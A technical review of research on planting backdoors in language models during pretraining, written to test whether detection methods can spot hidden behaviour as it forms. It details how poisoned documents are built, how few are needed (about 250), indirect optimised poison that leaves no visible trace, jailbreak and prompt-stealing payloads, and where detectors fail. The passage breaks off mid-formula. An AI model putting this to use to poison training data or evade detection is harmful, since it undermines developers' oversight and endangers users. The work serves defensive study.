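# Planting backdoors during pretraining to test whether hidden behaviour can be detected as it forms

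## What a planted backdoor is and what it can test

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour that the model shows only when a particular feature, such as a phrase, appears in its input. Researchers call the feature the trigger and the behaviour the payload. When the trigger is absent, the model behaves much as it would without the backdoor. Most research on backdoors is about security, since an attacker can install one by slipping documents into a model's training data. But researchers can also plant a backdoor to test detection methods. Because they know what the hidden behaviour is, what triggers it, and when training began to teach it, they can examine copies of the model saved from different points in training and check whether any measurement detects the behaviour as it forms.

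Researchers plant backdoors because they worry that a model might, without anyone intending it, come to act badly under rare conditions that its testers never think to try. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) counts deliberate underperformance on evaluations and censorship of particular topics among these conditional behaviours. When such a behaviour arises on its own, nobody knows at which training step it began, so nobody can tell whether a detector was early, late or wrong. Planting a backdoor gives researchers known answers to check the detector against.

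### Pretraining, loss and checkpoints

A language model is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, its weights. Given a stretch of text, it returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of making such a model: a program runs it over an enormous body of text, much of it from the public web, and adjusts the weights so that the predictions improve. The loss measures how bad the predictions are. For a text of n tokens x₁, …, xₙ and weights w, it is

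$$L(w) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_w(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}),$$

the average, over all tokens, of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A correct token that got probability 1/2 adds about 0.7 to the sum, and one that got 1/100 adds about 4.6.

In one training step, the program computes the loss on a batch of text, works out which direction to move each weight to lower that loss, and moves all the weights slightly that way. A full pretraining run for Pythia, an open family of models often used in this research, has about 143,000 steps. Each step covers 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or roughly two million tokens.

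A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights saved at a given training step. With many checkpoints, researchers can measure how a model changed during training long after the run has ended. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) follows behaviour through 18 training runs with 73 checkpoints each. Pythia's developers saved the optimiser's state (the running averages that the training program uses to size its adjustments) as well as the weights, which lets others resume a run from the middle with different data.

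After pretraining, developers usually train the model further on smaller, curated data to turn it into an assistant. Any further training of an existing model is called fine-tuning. Much of the evidence about detecting backdoors comes from fine-tuning, where the training is short and the original model is often available for comparison. These results may or may not carry over to pretraining.

### A harmless example

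Data poisoning means altering training data to change what a model learns. Here, a poisoned document is a training document that pairs the trigger with the payload.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor that makes a Pythia model switch from English to German. The trigger was three Latin-sounding words, "Servius Astrumando Harmoniastra". To make a poisoned document, they inserted the phrase at a random position in an ordinary text and replaced the next 300 tokens with their German translation. The training procedure didn't have to change, because giving German words more probability after the phrase lowers the loss on these documents, and training adjusts the weights to lower the loss. Ordinary text almost never contains the phrase, so training on it doesn't directly correct the behaviour.

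The same method works in much longer training runs. In *Gaperon* (2025), Godey and colleagues planted two backdoors in the pretraining data of their French-English models. One trigger phrase was meant to switch the text from English to French, and another from English to German. They used 25,600 poisoned samples for each, and each sample appeared once among trillions of other tokens. The smallest finished model, with 1.5 billion weights, switched language on about 90% of test texts containing a trigger, and the largest, with 24 billion, on about 99%. The team released the models publicly so that others could test detection methods on them.

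Three percentages describe how well such a backdoor works:

- Attack success rate is the share of triggered prompts on which the model shows the payload.
- Clean accuracy is the share of prompts without the trigger on which the model behaves normally.
- Near-trigger accuracy is the share of prompts with a similar but wrong trigger on which the model behaves normally.

Near-trigger accuracy measures how often a model behaves normally when it sees a phrase that resembles the trigger. A model that switches to German at any odd Latin phrase has learned a looser rule than its trainers intended. Souly and colleagues found that poisoning left clean accuracy unchanged but somewhat lowered near-trigger accuracy, which recovered quickly with further training on clean data. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026), a follow-up study of the Gaperon models, uses the same idea as a control,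 with ten fake triggers for each language that match the real one in total token length and tokens per word.

### What makes it a good test

The researcher controls when the poisoned documents enter training and, because the order of the training data is recorded, knows the step at which the first one appears. A comparable starting point is almost never known for a behaviour that emerges by itself.

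A planted backdoor is also hard to see from outside, which makes the test demanding. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) call a backdoor stealthy if a defender has trouble noticing any change in the model's behaviour or triggering the payload during an audit, and if only the intended trigger sets it off. Planted backdoors can come close to this, and in two studies the usual benchmark scores gave no reason to suspect one. When Souly and colleagues ran one of their poisoned Pythia models through eight standard benchmarks, no score differed from the clean model's by more than a percentage point. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a far more harmful behaviour and found a similarly small difference. At their largest model size, the poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, and the clean model averaged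 58.3%.

A researcher can also train a version of the model without the backdoor for comparison. The strictest comparison is with a paired clean run, which is identical to the poisoned run except that clean documents replace the poisoned ones. One mistake this guards against is crediting the poison with a behaviour that the model would have shown anyway. Hu and colleagues checked for this by giving triggered prompts to models they had trained without poison, and those models never produced the payload.

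The other mistake, subtler and probably more dangerous for this kind of work, is to take an ordinary effect of training for a sign of the backdoor. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, ran into this problem. He scored every token in the vocabulary by how strongly fine-tuning had changed the model's response to it, hoping that the trigger's tokens would stand out. But two unrelated, clean fine-tunes of the same model gave rankings that correlated at 0.78, so most of what the score measured had nothing to do with any backdoor. Pieces of the trigger ranked highest only after he rescaled each token's score against a handful of clean fine-tunes.

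Despite these advantages, most work on backdoors starts after training ends. *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* (2025) criticises the defence literature for focusing on finding backdoors in compromised models and paying little attention to how poisoned data alter the learning process.

### Three events that need not coincide

"The moment the model learned the backdoor" could mean when the data arrived, when the weights changed, or when the behaviour appeared.

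The exposure step is the first training step that includes a poisoned document. It is simple to identify, since the researcher can read it from the data log.

Every training step changes the weights, whether or not the batch contains poisoned documents. The first poisoned document affects them immediately, but it is one of perhaps a thousand documents in its batch, so its share of the change is small. It is therefore more useful to ask when the change becomes large or organised enough to measure than when it begins, and the answer will depend on the measurement method.

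The point at which the behaviour appears depends on the test used to measure it. Behavioural onset is the first checkpoint at which the triggered behaviour passes a chosen threshold, such as an attack success rate of 50%. The threshold must be fixed before anyone sees the curves, because otherwise it could be chosen to make a detector seem to detect the behaviour early.

These events can be almost simultaneous or far apart. When Souly and colleagues trained Pythia on batches made up entirely of poisoned samples, the attack success rate was high after four batches. By contrast, the behaviour that Hu and colleagues planted stayed rare through the end of pretraining and emerged only after later fine-tuning on clean data, which taught the model the conversational format of the test prompts. By the end of pretraining, the model had seen all the poisoned documents and its weights already held whatever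 it had learned from them, but a behavioural test of the pretraining checkpoints would have shown very little.

*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) examines the gap between weights and behaviour more directly, in models without backdoors. A language model computes a hidden state, a list of numbers that summarises the text so far, then uses a final matrix, the readout, to convert it into a score for each possible next token. For the text "The keys to the cabinet", a Pythia model at step 1,000 scored the wrong continuation "is" above the correct "are". When the researchers applied the readout from the end of training to the same hidden state, "are" scored higher. More generally, simple classifiers trained on the hidden states could tell singular subjects from plural ones before the model's outputs did. A model can therefore learn something earlier than its behaviour suggests.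 However, this delay occurs at the very start of training, since Pythia's readout reorganises between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through. A backdoor inserted halfway through would come long after that, so there may be less of a gap to exploit.

A detector that reads the weights or the hidden states would be useful if it raised an alarm inside such a gap. Lead time is the number of steps by which the alarm precedes behavioural onset. With invented figures, a timeline might look like this:

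| Training step | Event | Term |
|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | The first poisoned document enters a batch | Exposure step |
| 62,000 | An internal measurement crosses its alarm level | Alarm |
| 65,000 | Attack success rate first passes 50% | Behavioural onset |

The lead time here is 65,000 − 62,000 = 3,000 steps. An alarm at step 58,000 would be a false alarm because the model had not seen any poison by then. An alarm at step 66,000 would have a lead time of −1,000 steps, and a simple behavioural test with the trigger would have detected the backdoor first. If an alarm at step 62,000 also goes off in the paired clean run, it is not evidence of the backdoor.

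Checkpoint spacing limits these tests. If the behaviour takes four steps to appear and checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, the first checkpoint after poisoning already shows the payload, and no detector could have a positive lead time. Checkpoints have to be close together around the exposure step, or the poison has to be sparse enough that the behaviour builds up slowly.

### Measuring with and without the trigger

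A trigger-aware measurement uses the trigger, for example by feeding the Latin phrase to every checkpoint and recording how the hidden states respond, or by tracking the loss on triggered German text. It can only confirm a backdoor that the researcher already knows about, since anyone who has the phrase can type it in and see what happens. A trigger-blind measurement uses the weights, ordinary text, or anything else available to someone who doesn't know the trigger or the payload.

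A measurement tests monitoring only if it is made without knowledge of the trigger, because a real monitor would not know the trigger either. Guessing the trigger is impractical, since a vocabulary of fifty thousand tokens allows about 10¹⁴ three-token phrases.

In practice the line between the two is easy to blur. Hughes and colleagues argue that whether a backdoor is detectable depends on what the defender knows. Their defender knows which behaviour to worry about but not the trigger, so the setup is not fully trigger-blind as defined here. Their most successful method tried a long list of candidate tokens and ranked them by attack success rate. It found the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well, but the researchers had put the trigger on the list. Three methods that searched for the trigger with gradients never found it, and instead turned up generic strings that made the model misbehave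 for other reasons.

The method of Haselhorst and colleagues works without knowledge of the trigger or payload. They fine-tune a trusted model to copy the suspect model's internal activations on ordinary prompts, then look for prompts on which the two still disagree. In one experiment, the planted behaviour was to quote Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Disagreement on related prompts passed the alarm level within the first few dozen steps of the backdoor's training, before the backdoor worked reliably. This is encouraging, but it does not establish a positive lead time, because the backdoor was already misfiring on many prompts that should not have triggered it, so the behaviour was arguably visible too.

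The curve also tracks groups of prompts that the researchers already knew were close to the trigger. An auditor without that knowledge would have to pick those groups out of 518. The method relies on the trigger being close in meaning to other text, as an obsession with Harry Potter is but three nonsense Latin words are not. Haselhorst and colleagues do not expect it to locate an arbitrary memorised string from ordinary prompts alone.

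The experiment can test whether the backdoor leaves a mark in the checkpoints and whether someone who did not know about it would notice. Measurements that use the trigger phrase are the right tool for the first question. They are worth making early, because if nothing shows up even with the phrase, a search without it is unlikely to succeed. If they do find a mark, that is only weak evidence that a monitor who doesn't know the phrase would notice it.

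### The order of the experiment

The researcher first chooses a trigger and a payload that a pretraining checkpoint can already display, then trains a model (or resumes a saved run), inserting poisoned documents from a known step onwards, and trains a paired clean run alongside. The number of poisoned documents needed has to be found by experiment. The researcher then tests each checkpoint with the trigger, without it and with near-triggers to find when the behaviour begins. Next, the researcher measures the same checkpoints' losses, gradients, weights and activations, estimates their learning coefficient (a measure of how complex the trained solution is, based on how fast the loss rises when the weights are disturbed), and compares the checkpoints with a reference model. The researcher scores the resulting alarms for lead time and false alarms, and only then asks what they imply for dangerous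 behaviour that nobody planted. As of October 2026, no published study appears to have run this whole sequence with learning-coefficient estimates, so the evidence for its separate steps comes from different experiments, many of them on fine-tuned models.

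## Choosing a trigger and a behaviour that can be measured during pretraining

A pretrained model continues whatever text it is given, so it may well answer a harmful request, because nobody has trained it to refuse yet. This makes compliance with harmful requests, which would otherwise be the most interesting payload to plant, a poor choice during pretraining. If a researcher poisons the data so that the model complies whenever a certain phrase appears, a pretraining checkpoint complies with or without the phrase, so a high attack success rate is not evidence of a backdoor.

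Souly and colleagues would have preferred to use a jailbreak backdoor, which switches off a model's safety training. But to score one, they would have had to finish every pretraining run and then train each model to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. They therefore sort backdoor behaviours by whether they are normal for the model at the time of poisoning. A model that has had no safety training normally completes harmful text, so researchers can't score a jailbreak backdoor until after that training. Switching to German halfway through an English text is abnormal at every stage, so they can score it at every checkpoint.

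One workaround would be to copy each checkpoint, briefly safety-train the copy, and score that. This would take a lot of compute, and the score would be hard to interpret because it would reflect both the checkpoint and the extra training. Later training can bring out a planted behaviour, as Hu and colleagues found, and it can also remove one.

An abnormal payload can still be hard to score if the test prompts use a format the model hasn't learned, as happened with the behaviour that Hu and colleagues planted. A test during pretraining should use a payload that can appear in ordinary running text.

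### The first pretraining experiments

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, were the first to poison the pretraining of large language models and check which effects remained after the models were trained into chatbots. They trained models of five sizes, from about 600 million to 7 billion weights, with the architecture of OLMo, an open model family. Each model saw 100 billion tokens, roughly 5% of a full OLMo run, and 0.1% of those tokens were poison.

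They pursued four objectives, each in separate models:

- Gibberish: the model answers with random characters when it sees the trigger.
- Prompt stealing: the model repeats its prompt, which might contain private instructions, when it sees the trigger.
- Jailbreak: the model complies with harmful requests when it sees the trigger.
- Belief change: the model prefers one product to a competitor, or gets a factual comparison wrong. There is no trigger, so this one is poisoning without a backdoor.

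After pretraining, the team fine-tuned the models on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and compared them with models trained without poisoned data. Gibberish survived best, appearing on up to 100% of triggered prompts. Without the trigger, the poisoned models answered as fluently as the clean ones. Prompt stealing also survived, and worked better in larger models. Belief change shifted the models' preferences towards the planted answers. Only the jailbreak failed to survive, judging by a safety classifier that rated the poisoned models no less safe than the clean ones.

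In the jailbreak test, the poisoned models often produced incoherent text when the trigger was in the prompt, and the clean models did not. A classifier that detects only harmful answers missed this effect. A researcher who relied on that score alone would have concluded that there was no backdoor, even though the trigger was changing the output.

The study also provides little evidence about when these behaviours appeared. Zhang and colleagues wrote their poisoned documents as chats, which made most of the payloads hard to score before fine-tuning, so they give only sample outputs from that stage. In one sample, a 7-billion-parameter model repeated a 50-token prompt exactly.

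Later work has found mixed results on whether backdoors planted during pretraining survive fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues needed only a few hundred poisoned documents to plant a gibberish backdoor in models of every size they tried, but the backdoors did not last through later fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues planted a harmful action that did last, more strongly in larger models, and showed that survival depended heavily on how they had written the poisoned documents. Survival matters much less to a researcher testing detectors during pretraining than to an attacker, because the researcher can score the checkpoints before any fine-tuning.

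### Comparing the payloads

The language switch that Souly and colleagues used makes a fifth candidate.

| Payload | What the researcher measures | Can raw checkpoints be scored? | Nearest real danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | How improbable the output is as text | Yes | A model that fails on purpose under rare conditions |
| Language switch | Share of outputs in the wrong language | Yes, once the model can write both languages | A coherent change of behaviour under rare conditions |
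| Prompt stealing | Share of the prompt that the output repeats | Yes, compared with a clean model | Leaking private data |
| Belief change | Which of two answers gets more probability | Yes, compared with a clean model | Hidden bias or covert advertising |
| Jailbreak | Share of harmful requests that the model answers | No | Help with dangerous tasks |

Gibberish is the easiest behaviour to plant and recognise, but it resembles real dangers the least. After the trigger, the model stops producing language. Souly and colleagues describe this as a collapse of the model's output and contrast it with the language switch, which changes the output in a specific way but leaves it coherent. A detector might pick up the collapse and miss anything subtler, so success on gibberish alone would be weak evidence that it can detect other hidden behaviour.

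Another advantage of the language switch is that anyone can check whether a text is in German. Souly and colleagues also argue that the score barely depends on how capable the model is. But a model can apparently pass the switching test while its German is too weak for researchers to study how the switch works. Gaperon, a model with 8 billion weights, switched to German on 98.3% of triggered texts in its developers' own test, yet *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) got only noisy results from the model's German trigger, which it attributes to the small amount of German in the training data. It seems safest to pick a language the model writes well, and to start poisoning only after it has learned to do so.

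Prompt stealing and belief change need more careful baselines. Zhang and colleagues score prompt stealing by finding the longest sequence of tokens that appears in the same order in both prompt and output, allowing gaps, and dividing its length by the length of the prompt. If 40 tokens of a 50-token prompt come back in order, the score is 0.8. But almost any two English texts share some common words in the same order, so an ordinary continuation also scores above zero. For belief change, the researcher compares the probabilities the model assigns to two fixed sentences, such as "HP makes more reliable printers than Epson" and its reverse. This requires no text generation, so testing hundreds of checkpoints takes little compute. A clean model will also favour one brand, so the researcher has to measure how far the preference differs from a clean model's. The preference would also have to depend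 on a trigger to count as a backdoor.

For this experiment, the language switch looks like the best main payload, with gibberish as an easier second one. Both are harmless, whereas a harmful payload would make it dangerous to share the saved checkpoints, which other researchers need to repeat the measurements. Zhang and colleagues similarly propose that developers plant benign backdoors in large pretraining runs, partly to give future detection methods a benchmark. The drawback is that harmless payloads are less realistic. Even a coherent switch into German is a simple behaviour, and a detector that finds it might still miss a model that behaves deceptively.

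### Scoring a checkpoint

The table below applies the three scores to a language switch in the training run sketched earlier, where the first poisoned document appears at step 60,000. The counts are invented, and each score uses 200 prompts.

| Training step | Triggered prompts that switch to German (attack success rate) | Plain prompts that stay in English (clean accuracy) | Near-trigger prompts that stay in English (near-trigger accuracy) |
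|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 0 (0%) | 200 (100%) | 200 (100%) |
| 62,000 | 70 (35%) | 199 (99.5%) | 150 (75%) |
| 65,000 | 130 (65%) | 199 (99.5%) | 184 (92%) |

If behavioural onset is defined as an attack success rate of 50%, it comes at step 65,000. But the near-trigger column shows that by step 62,000 the model was already switching to German on a quarter of the prompts with the wrong phrase. An internal alarm at step 62,000 would be credited with a lead time of 3,000 steps, even though someone trying out odd Latin phrases could have found the behaviour by chance at that point.

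With samples this small, the percentages are also rough. The usual 95% margin for a proportion p measured on n prompts is about

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

which for 35% of 200 prompts comes to about 7 percentage points either way. The half-point drop in clean accuracy is a single prompt.

The number of attempts per prompt matters even more. Hu and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each prompt and counted a success if at least one contained the payload. That makes sense for an attacker, who can keep trying, but a model that shows the payload on only 5% of attempts would have about an 81% chance of success on each prompt (1 − 0.95³²), if the attempts are independent. In one of their settings, the largest models scored 92.0% after the first round of fine-tuning when any of 32 attempts counted, and 48.7% when they averaged over single attempts. With a 50% threshold, onset would have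 occurred by that measurement under the first method but not under the second. The researcher therefore has to fix both the number of attempts and the threshold in advance.

Repeated training runs are also worth the expense. In the same setting, Hu and colleagues trained three models that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines a run's random choices. At the end of pretraining, the share of prompts with at least one success ranged from 1.3% to 85.0%. From a single run, they could have concluded either that the behaviour was nearly absent or that it was well established.

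Gibberish needs a different measure. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss L that a scoring model assigns to a text:

$$\text{perplexity} = e^{L}.$$

Low perplexity means that the scoring model could predict the text well. A perplexity of 100 corresponds to a typical probability of 1 in 100 for each token. Two invented four-token texts show the range:

| Text | Probability of each token | Average loss | Perplexity |
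|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary English | 1/2, 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 1.04 | 2.8 |
| Gibberish | 1/100, 1/1,000, 1/1,000, 1/10,000 | 6.91 | 1,000 |

Zhang and colleagues scored answers with a separate chat model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and counted any answer with a perplexity above 100 as gibberish. Souly and colleagues instead compared the perplexity of each model's output with and without the trigger, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. Comparing the two outputs suits a series of checkpoints better, because early in pretraining a model writes badly whether or not the trigger is there. Using the same scoring model throughout also helps, because any change in the score then comes from the checkpoint.

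### Fixed phrases and triggers defined by meaning

The simplest trigger is a fixed phrase that almost never occurs in ordinary text. The researcher can search the training data to confirm that the phrase is absent before the chosen step, so the step at which the model first sees it is known exactly. Near-triggers are easy to construct, and nobody has to judge whether a prompt contains the trigger.

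A trigger can also be a property of the text. Souly and colleagues review earlier work on triggers that depend on sentence structure, writing style, punctuation or mentions of events after a model's release. They point out that a trigger could also be a way of writing common to one social group, which would aim the payload at that group's members. Dangerous behaviour that arises by itself would probably depend on a property of this kind, such as signs that nobody is checking the output. A model seems unlikely to start misbehaving only after three nonsense words unless someone had trained it to.

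A trigger based on a topic makes the test more realistic but the ground truth less certain. If the trigger is any mention of the sea, ordinary documents about the sea have been in the data from the start, and they continue in English, so each one trains the model against the backdoor. Researchers could also disagree about whether a text about a harbour counts as triggered, plain or near-trigger. They could reduce the problem by choosing a narrow topic, such as lighthouses, and removing every document about it from the clean data. That would make the exposure step exact again, but the training set would be slightly artificial.

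As a middle option, Hu and colleagues used a family of ordinary-looking strings that share one word. Their largest models responded about as often to members of the family that were missing from the poisoned data (92.0%) as to members that were in it (92.2%). The models had learned the general pattern, so the unseen strings were true triggers. A researcher who had listed them as near-triggers would have recorded very poor near-trigger accuracy and wrongly concluded that the backdoor was imprecise.

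The choice of trigger can also favour one detector over another, since a method like that of Haselhorst and colleagues would probably not work on a nonsense phrase. It makes sense to start with a fixed phrase, which gives the clearest answers, and then repeat the experiment with a trigger defined by meaning before claiming that a detector works in general.

### Poison that never shows the behaviour

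With either kind of trigger, the training data normally contain documents in which the payload follows the trigger, and someone who suspected the right phrase could find them with a text search. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025, presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026) removed this trace. It taught models to give secret responses to secret prompts, neither of which occurred anywhere in the training data. It used gradient-based optimisation, which adjusts a text step by step according to its calculated effect on a model, to produce poisoned text that teaches the secret indirectly.

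The poison made up less than 0.005% of the training tokens and did not lower the models' benchmark scores. The method is meant to protect dataset owners, who can plant a secret in their data and then query a finished model to find out whether its developer trained on it. Bouaziz and colleagues report a p-value below 10⁻⁵⁵, meaning that a model that had never seen the dataset would have less than that chance of matching the secret so well.

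Indirect poison removes one shortcut that a detector might use. With a language-switch backdoor, a detector might respond to the odd documents, which switch language in mid-sentence, rather than to the behaviour the model is learning. Indirect poison contains no examples of the behaviour, so a detector that relied on seeing them would fail. However, optimised text may look odd in its own way, which could offer a different shortcut. Indirect poison is also closer to the real worry in one respect, because a dangerous behaviour that nobody planted would come from the combined effect of documents that don't display it. It is harder to set up than a language switch, so it suits a second experiment better than a first.

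### Gaperon as a ready-made testbed

A researcher who cannot afford to pretrain a model can start with the Gaperon models, which already contain two harmless language-switching backdoors. The UK AI Security Institute supplied the poisoned data, and *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* reproduces some of the training samples. One describes the characters in a fantasy novel, "including a pyro-nervous", then gives the three-word Latin trigger and continues in German, "Hexe und ein androgyner Totenbeschwörer" (witch and an androgynous necromancer). The German continues the English sentence from where it breaks off, so the model learns to change language while keeping to the subject.

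The developers released the models in October 2025 without the intermediate checkpoints, but have since published those of the 8-billion-weight model. ALMAnaCH, the team at the French research institute Inria that built the models, hosts them on the model-sharing site Hugging Face as *Gaperon-8B Checkpoints*, with each checkpoint stored under its training step. Anyone can now measure the two backdoors at successive checkpoints and look for the point at which each one appears. The developers' published test, on 1,000 documents that were not in the training data, covers only the finished models.

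The models have drawbacks as a test of early warning. According to *Gaperon*, the poisoned samples are spread through the whole pretraining corpus, so there is no long clean stretch at the start to show how a detector behaves before any poison appears. All the released models contain the poison, so there is no matching clean run for comparison. The developers also changed the mix of training data fairly often during the 8-billion-weight run, and a detector might respond to one of those changes. The models also contain 130 planted pieces of invented knowledge, which could confuse a search for the backdoors or serve as another target for detection.

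Continuing to train a finished model gives researchers a definite starting point. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) planted eight backdoors in Qwen3 and Llama 3 models this way, and added those that Gaperon lacked to the Gaperon models. It cut ordinary web texts after 25 to 50 words, then inserted a trigger and the behaviour it should produce. Researchers know that the model contained none of the new backdoors before this extra training, and they know the exact step at which it was first exposed to each one. But the model has already learned most of what it will learn, so detecting a backdoor at this stage would be weaker evidence that the same detector would work in the middle of pretraining, when much else in the model is still changing.

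## Inserting the poisoned data at a known step, and when the behaviour appears

A researcher can scatter poisoned documents at random through the whole pretraining run, roughly as an attacker's web pages would arrive, or resume training from a saved checkpoint and insert them in a short block. Scattering exposes the model gradually, so no single moment separates a clean model from a backdoored one. Inserting a block makes the change sharp, and the change can be complete within a few steps. Souly and colleagues tried both, and most of what is known about how much poison each design needs comes from their experiments.

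### Scattering documents through a whole run

For the scattered design, Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. Each size got about 20 training tokens per weight, a common rule for getting the best model out of a fixed amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount, which made eight combinations of model size and dataset size. They trained each combination with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, using three random seeds for each number of documents (8 × 3 × 3 = 72).

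Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then gibberish made of 400 to 900 tokens picked at random from the vocabulary. With 100 of these documents, the backdoor did not work. With 250, it worked at every model size, and by the end of training the trigger raised the perplexity of the output by more than 200. The threshold for success was a rise of 50.

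The 13-billion-weight model trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one, yet the same 250 documents were enough. A poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens, so the poison made up a tiny share of its 260 billion training tokens:

$$\frac{250 \times 1{,}680}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} = \frac{420{,}000}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.0000016 = 0.00016\%.$$

Poisoned text made up 0.0035% of the roughly 12 billion tokens used to train the 600-million-weight model. At the 0.1% rate that Zhang and colleagues used, a 260-billion-token run would contain about 155,000 poisoned documents of this length. Zhang and colleagues trained all their models on the same amount of text, so their results could not show whether the share or the number of poisoned documents mattered.

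The number of poisoned documents also seems to determine when the behaviour appears. Models of different sizes began to produce gibberish after seeing similar numbers of poisoned documents, most consistently in the runs with 500. If 100 documents are too few and 250 are enough, the behaviour should appear between 40% and 100% of the way through a 250-document run, and between 20% and 50% of the way through a 500-document run. These wide ranges are inferred from the total number of poisoned documents in each run.

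In the 13-billion-parameter run with 250 poisoned documents, one appeared about every billion tokens, which would be about every 500 steps with batches as large as Pythia's. The backdoor builds up from many small, widely spaced updates while the rest of the model is also changing. This leaves plenty of time for an early alarm but makes the alarm hard to interpret. An alarm a third of the way through might be a response to the first 80 or so poisoned documents or to something the model had learned from ordinary text. To tell the two apart, the researcher would need a paired clean run from the beginning, which means running pretraining twice.

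### Inserting a block into a resumed run

Resuming from a checkpoint takes much less compute than training from scratch. Souly and colleagues took the 6.9-billion-weight Pythia model at steps 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of its 143,000 and trained each copy on batches of only poisoned sequences, to plant a backdoor that makes the model switch to German. Attack success was high after about four batches at all three checkpoints, so the amount of clean text the model had already seen made little difference. These runs all used the same low learning rate (the setting that scales the size of each weight change). With Pythia's original rates, the backdoor took about as many batches, but the results at step 35,000 were noisier. *Pythia* (2023) reports a similar pattern for memorised text, which it models as spread evenly through training rather than concentrated near the start or the end.

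They also fitted a formula to the Pythia results:

$$\text{attack success rate} \approx 0.0047^{\,0.37^{b}}.$$

Their appendix calls b the number of poisoned samples, but the formula matches the four-batch result only if b counts whole poisoned batches. On that reading, it gives:

| Fully poisoned batches | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted attack success rate | 0.5% | 14% | 48% | 76% | 90% | 96% |

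The curve is smooth, but even with a checkpoint at every step, a detector could give very little early warning. With a 50% threshold, onset comes at the third poisoned batch, so an alarm at the first would come two steps early. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit about as well, so the exact values matter less than the curve's shape.

Four full batches contain 4 × 1,024 = 4,096 poisoned sequences, about sixteen times the 250 documents that were enough in the scattered runs. This comparison is rough because the payloads and models differ, but another experiment also suggests that the model needs more poisoned sequences when they are concentrated in fewer batches. Starting from step 71,000, Souly and colleagues varied the share of poison in each poisoned batch (10%, 25% or 50%) and how often such a batch came up (every step, every second step or every fifth). The model needed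 more poisoned sequences when each poisoned batch contained a larger share of them, but the spacing between those batches hardly changed the number.

They hypothesise that the model needs a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data. In each step, the training program averages the gradients of all the sequences in the batch and updates the weights once. If 500 of those sequences train the same behaviour, the average points more firmly in that direction, but the weights are still updated only once, and optimisers of the kind used here limit the size of the update. The program can compute a new gradient that reflects what the model has yet to learn only after that update. So 500 poisoned sequences spread across 500 batches should teach the backdoor far better than 500 in the same batch.

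Souly and colleagues leave this for others to test, and they saw the effect only when batches contained a lot of poison. When poison is rare, a batch usually contains at most one poisoned document, so the number of poisoned documents is about the same as the number of training steps that include poison. That would explain why counting documents worked so well in the scattered runs.

For detection, this suggests a compromise between the two designs. The researcher can resume from a clean checkpoint, so the exposure step is exact, but add only about one poisoned sequence to each batch, so the behaviour builds up much more slowly. Souly and colleagues came close to this in 300-step runs with poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%. The lowest rate is about one sequence in a batch of 1,024. Across all rates, attack success again depended mainly on how many poisoned sequences the model had seen.

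### How the backdoor fades

Once the poisoned documents stop, further clean training slowly weakens the backdoor. Souly and colleagues gave the step-142,000 checkpoint five poisoned batches, then trained it on clean data for the remaining 995 steps of Pythia's schedule. Attack success fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps t:

$$\text{attack success rate} \approx a - b\log_{10} t.$$

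Each tenfold increase in clean training therefore lowers the rate by about the same number of percentage points. With invented values of a = 100 and b = 10, the rate would be 90% after 10 clean steps, 80% after 100 and 70% after 1,000. Most of the drop comes early, and the rest can take a very long time.

How the poison is inserted also affects how long the backdoor lasts. Souly and colleagues compared three mixtures that had all reached nearly 100% attack success and followed them through at least 1,700 clean steps. Attack success for one mixture fell faster than for another at first, but was higher after 3,000 steps. They didn't draw a general rule from three cases, which seems right. The fading also provides a second test of a detector. If the detector's signal comes from the backdoor, one would expect it to weaken as the behaviour does. A signal that stayed high might mean that the weights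 still encode the backdoor after the model has stopped acting on it, or that the detector was measuring something else.

Fine-tuning removed the backdoor much faster. In an appendix, Souly and colleagues treated German output as a stand-in for harmful output and trained the poisoned Pythia models to answer German questions in English. After 250 steps, the attack's success rate was close to zero, whether or not they had first trained the model to follow instructions. They did not run this test on the 72 gibberish models, and they say that whether backdoors survive realistic post-training remains an open question.

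Their fine-tuning data taught the exact opposite of the payload, and a developer would need to know at least roughly what the payload was to create such data. Ordinary post-training can leave a backdoor in place. The one Hu and colleagues planted still had a 92.7% success rate in their largest model after three rounds of post-training on clean data.

### A theory of how the trigger detector forms

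These experiments show that a few hundred documents can be enough, but they don't explain why. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, studied a model simple enough to solve exactly. It sorts points into two classes, positive and negative, which form two noisy clusters centred at μ and −μ. An attacker takes a fraction π of the positive points, shifts each by a distance α in a direction v, and relabels them as negative. The shift is the trigger, and α measures how conspicuous it is. The model computes

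$$f(x) = w\cdot x + \frac{\beta}{2}(u\cdot x)^2 + c$$

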